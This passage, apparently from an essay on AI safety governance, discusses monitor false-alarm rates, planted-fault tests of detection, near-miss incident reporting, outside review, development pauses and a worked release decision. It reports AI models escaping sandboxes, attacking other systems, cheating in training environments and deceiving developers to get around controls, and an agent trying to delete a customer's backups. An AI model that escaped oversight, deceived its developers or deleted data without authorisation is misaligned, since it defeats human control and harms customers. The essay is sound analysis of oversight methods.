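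False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves something dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless tasks. In ten million tasks, it would raise 90 genuine alerts and about 10,000 false ones, or roughly 111 false alerts for every genuine one. Reviewers would learn from experience not to worry about alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

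### Planting faults to measure detection

Finding no failures is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught any that occurred. Developers can test this by planting harmless imitations of a failure in ordinary work, without telling the people monitoring it, and counting how many they catch. This gives an estimate of the detection probability, which a clean record can't provide.

Even a test with only 20 planted faults is useful. If staff catch all 20, the company can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar failures. If they catch 18, that figure drops to 72%. If staff would notice 86% of failures, twenty clean releases would raise an assessor's confidence in the controls from 50% to about 70%, compared with 55% if staff would notice only 20% of failures.

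Planted faults may also keep people alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans partly for this reason. An AI developer whose staff almost never see a malicious command has the same problem, although reading a command is a different task from scanning a picture.

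Developers do something similar when they attack their own controls. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have a model try to escape the sandbox before each evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. These exercises can reveal holes in the controls. If the people monitoring the models don't know about an exercise, it also measures how well they detect escape attempts.

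Developers need to test the whole monitoring process, including the people involved, because a high score for the monitor alone can't show how many attacks would come to the attention of someone who could act on them. As of February, Anthropic had not tested the whole process for its coding monitor.

Imitations also reflect what their designers thought of. Another Anthropic experiment suggests a way around this. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and launched attacks on other systems that nobody had scripted. Anthropic used the model to study how misbehaviour arises, but a developer could also use one like it to find out what its monitors miss.

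### Near-miss reporting

People often know about problems that no search would find, and near-miss reporting is meant to get them to share what they know. It also addresses the habit of counting a lucky escape as a success. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined reporting systems in nine American industries for lessons that could be applied to AI. They count a near miss as an incident, but not a flaw that has yet to meet the conditions in which it could do damage.

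The confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System has been called the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the system. Because NASA cannot punish airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, people are more willing to tell it about their mistakes.

Wei and Heim found that few systems work both for learning from incidents and for holding people responsible for them, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report what happened. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. OpenAI faces the same conflict on a smaller scale. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the senior leaders who run training are directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and the company considers this in their performance reviews.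 That gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also to describe an awkward one as minor.

A reporting scheme only works if people recognise near misses. The NASA study that Madsen co-wrote, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, 2016), supports a simple remedy, having leaders stress safety. But the study measured recognition, so it can't show how many accidents such messages prevent. Wei and Heim's case studies similarly show how established industries collect reports without showing how much safer the reports made those industries.

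Laws mostly require reports after harm has occurred. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the public can report incidents too. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to count only if it fits that exception.

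The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", a term that likewise covers events that have led to harm. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Neither law does much to collect reports of the minor escapes that developers could learn from with the least harm.

The events of July suggest that wider reporting could prompt developers to check their own systems sooner. If a confidential scheme had passed on what an OpenAI team saw in late May, Anthropic might have searched its logs in June instead of waiting for news of the Hugging Face breach. Such a scheme would have to handle reports carefully, because a description of how a model escaped can also help an attacker.

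### Outside reviewers and internal dissent

Staff who trust their controls may interpret a near miss charitably, and information can get lost before it reaches the people in charge. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the original decision, and with enough access they can find mistakes that a company's own approval process missed. In 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's employee survey. That November, after an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was accelerating.

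However, METR can only review what a developer lets it see. In the published version of the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't check. METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was also brief and didn't cover the first warning signs. A reviewer who needs the developer's permission to come back has a reason to soften its criticism. Guaranteed access and a right to publish would make reviewers less dependent on developers, at some risk of leaking secrets.

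Developers can also assign people to disagree. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. A confident majority therefore cannot outvote one worried reviewer. However, all the reviewers work for the company, like the inside directors whose boards were less effective at restraining overpriced acquisitions.

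In a premortem, every member of a team imagines that their plan has already failed and writes down why. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal, and it takes perhaps an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein, who invented the method, has written that people are 30% better at identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

The study behind that figure, *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), provides weaker support. It found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for events they were told were certain, but whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. It didn't test whether the explanations were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it. That is the intended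 effect, but it is an improvement only if people were overconfident in the plan. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that a model is safe.

All of these reviews can become a formality. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. This is less true now that developers work under great time pressure and AI can write a coherent document that nobody involved understands. The Nimrod's safety case took people almost four years and was still an empty exercise, and AI can now produce such a document in an afternoon.

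Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether the people who approve a release can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. Those people would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it improved the analysis. But they haven't given the tests to any real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether executives would take them seriously or learn to recite the answers.

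### Slowing down

Both companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| When | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared each kind of work separately |
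| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

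A pause gives people time to find a mistake in an estimate and relieves the pressure to explain it away, though it doesn't itself correct the mistake. The conditions for ending a pause matter more than its length. In early July, OpenAI resumed testing after quick repairs, and its agents were soon back on the internet. In August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Anthropic also set exit criteria when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet them before returning to its old job.

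A company's confidence in its controls affects whether it pauses. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, since Anthropic's pause was narrower, but the first sounds much more confident.

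Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no incident prompted it, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei also announced an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait is likely to reveal frequent faults but not rare ones. A fault that appears about once every 14 days on average has a 63% chance of appearing during the wait, while one that appears about every 100 days has a 13% chance.

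The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. By this estimate, the delay gives the world very little extra time. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to repair a control that would otherwise have failed, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

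The most serious objection to pausing is that competitors may keep going. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits on capability, but it hasn't specified the first limit or how to pass the check. OpenAI's own framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One developer's overconfidence could therefore lead another to lower its standards, even if the second had judged the risk correctly.

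The objection applies mainly to long pauses. Planting faults, searching old transcripts and holding a premortem take little time compared with training a model, so competition is a weak excuse for skipping them.

### A release decision using several practices

Suppose the company's twenty-first model is an agent that will run programs on customers' computers. Before the trial, staff write down the claim they hope to support, which is that the agent does something seriously harmful and unauthorised in fewer than one job in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 jobs with no such failure would be enough to support the claim if staff noticed every failure.

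To find out how many failures its monitors and reviewers notice, the company plants 40 harmless imitation failures in a rehearsal. They catch 30. Allowing for chance, the true detection probability could be as low as 61%, so the company extends the trial to about 4,900 jobs and caps it there. In a premortem, someone imagines that the agent has wiped a customer's backups, so staff add attempts to delete backups to the list of things to search for. They agree to stop the trial if the agent takes a seriously harmful action or attempts one that only a last barrier prevents.

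There are no alerts in the first 2,000 jobs, but the scheduled search then finds a job in which the agent tried to delete a customer's backups to free up space. The attempt failed only because the customer hadn't given the agent permission. The team that built the agent argues that the permissions worked, but the employee assigned to dissent points out that many customers will grant that permission after release. Under the rule, the attempt counts as a failure. One failure in 2,000 jobs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.24%, even if staff missed nothing else, so the company can't support its claim.

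The company takes away the agent's ability to delete files and restarts the trial from zero, because it is now testing a different system. An outside reviewer gets the full transcripts of both trials. If the new version completes 4,900 jobs without a failure, the company will release it to customers like those in the trial, under a safety case that lapses if anyone restores the ability to delete files. The second trial takes several weeks, and before it ends a competitor may well start selling an agent that can delete files.
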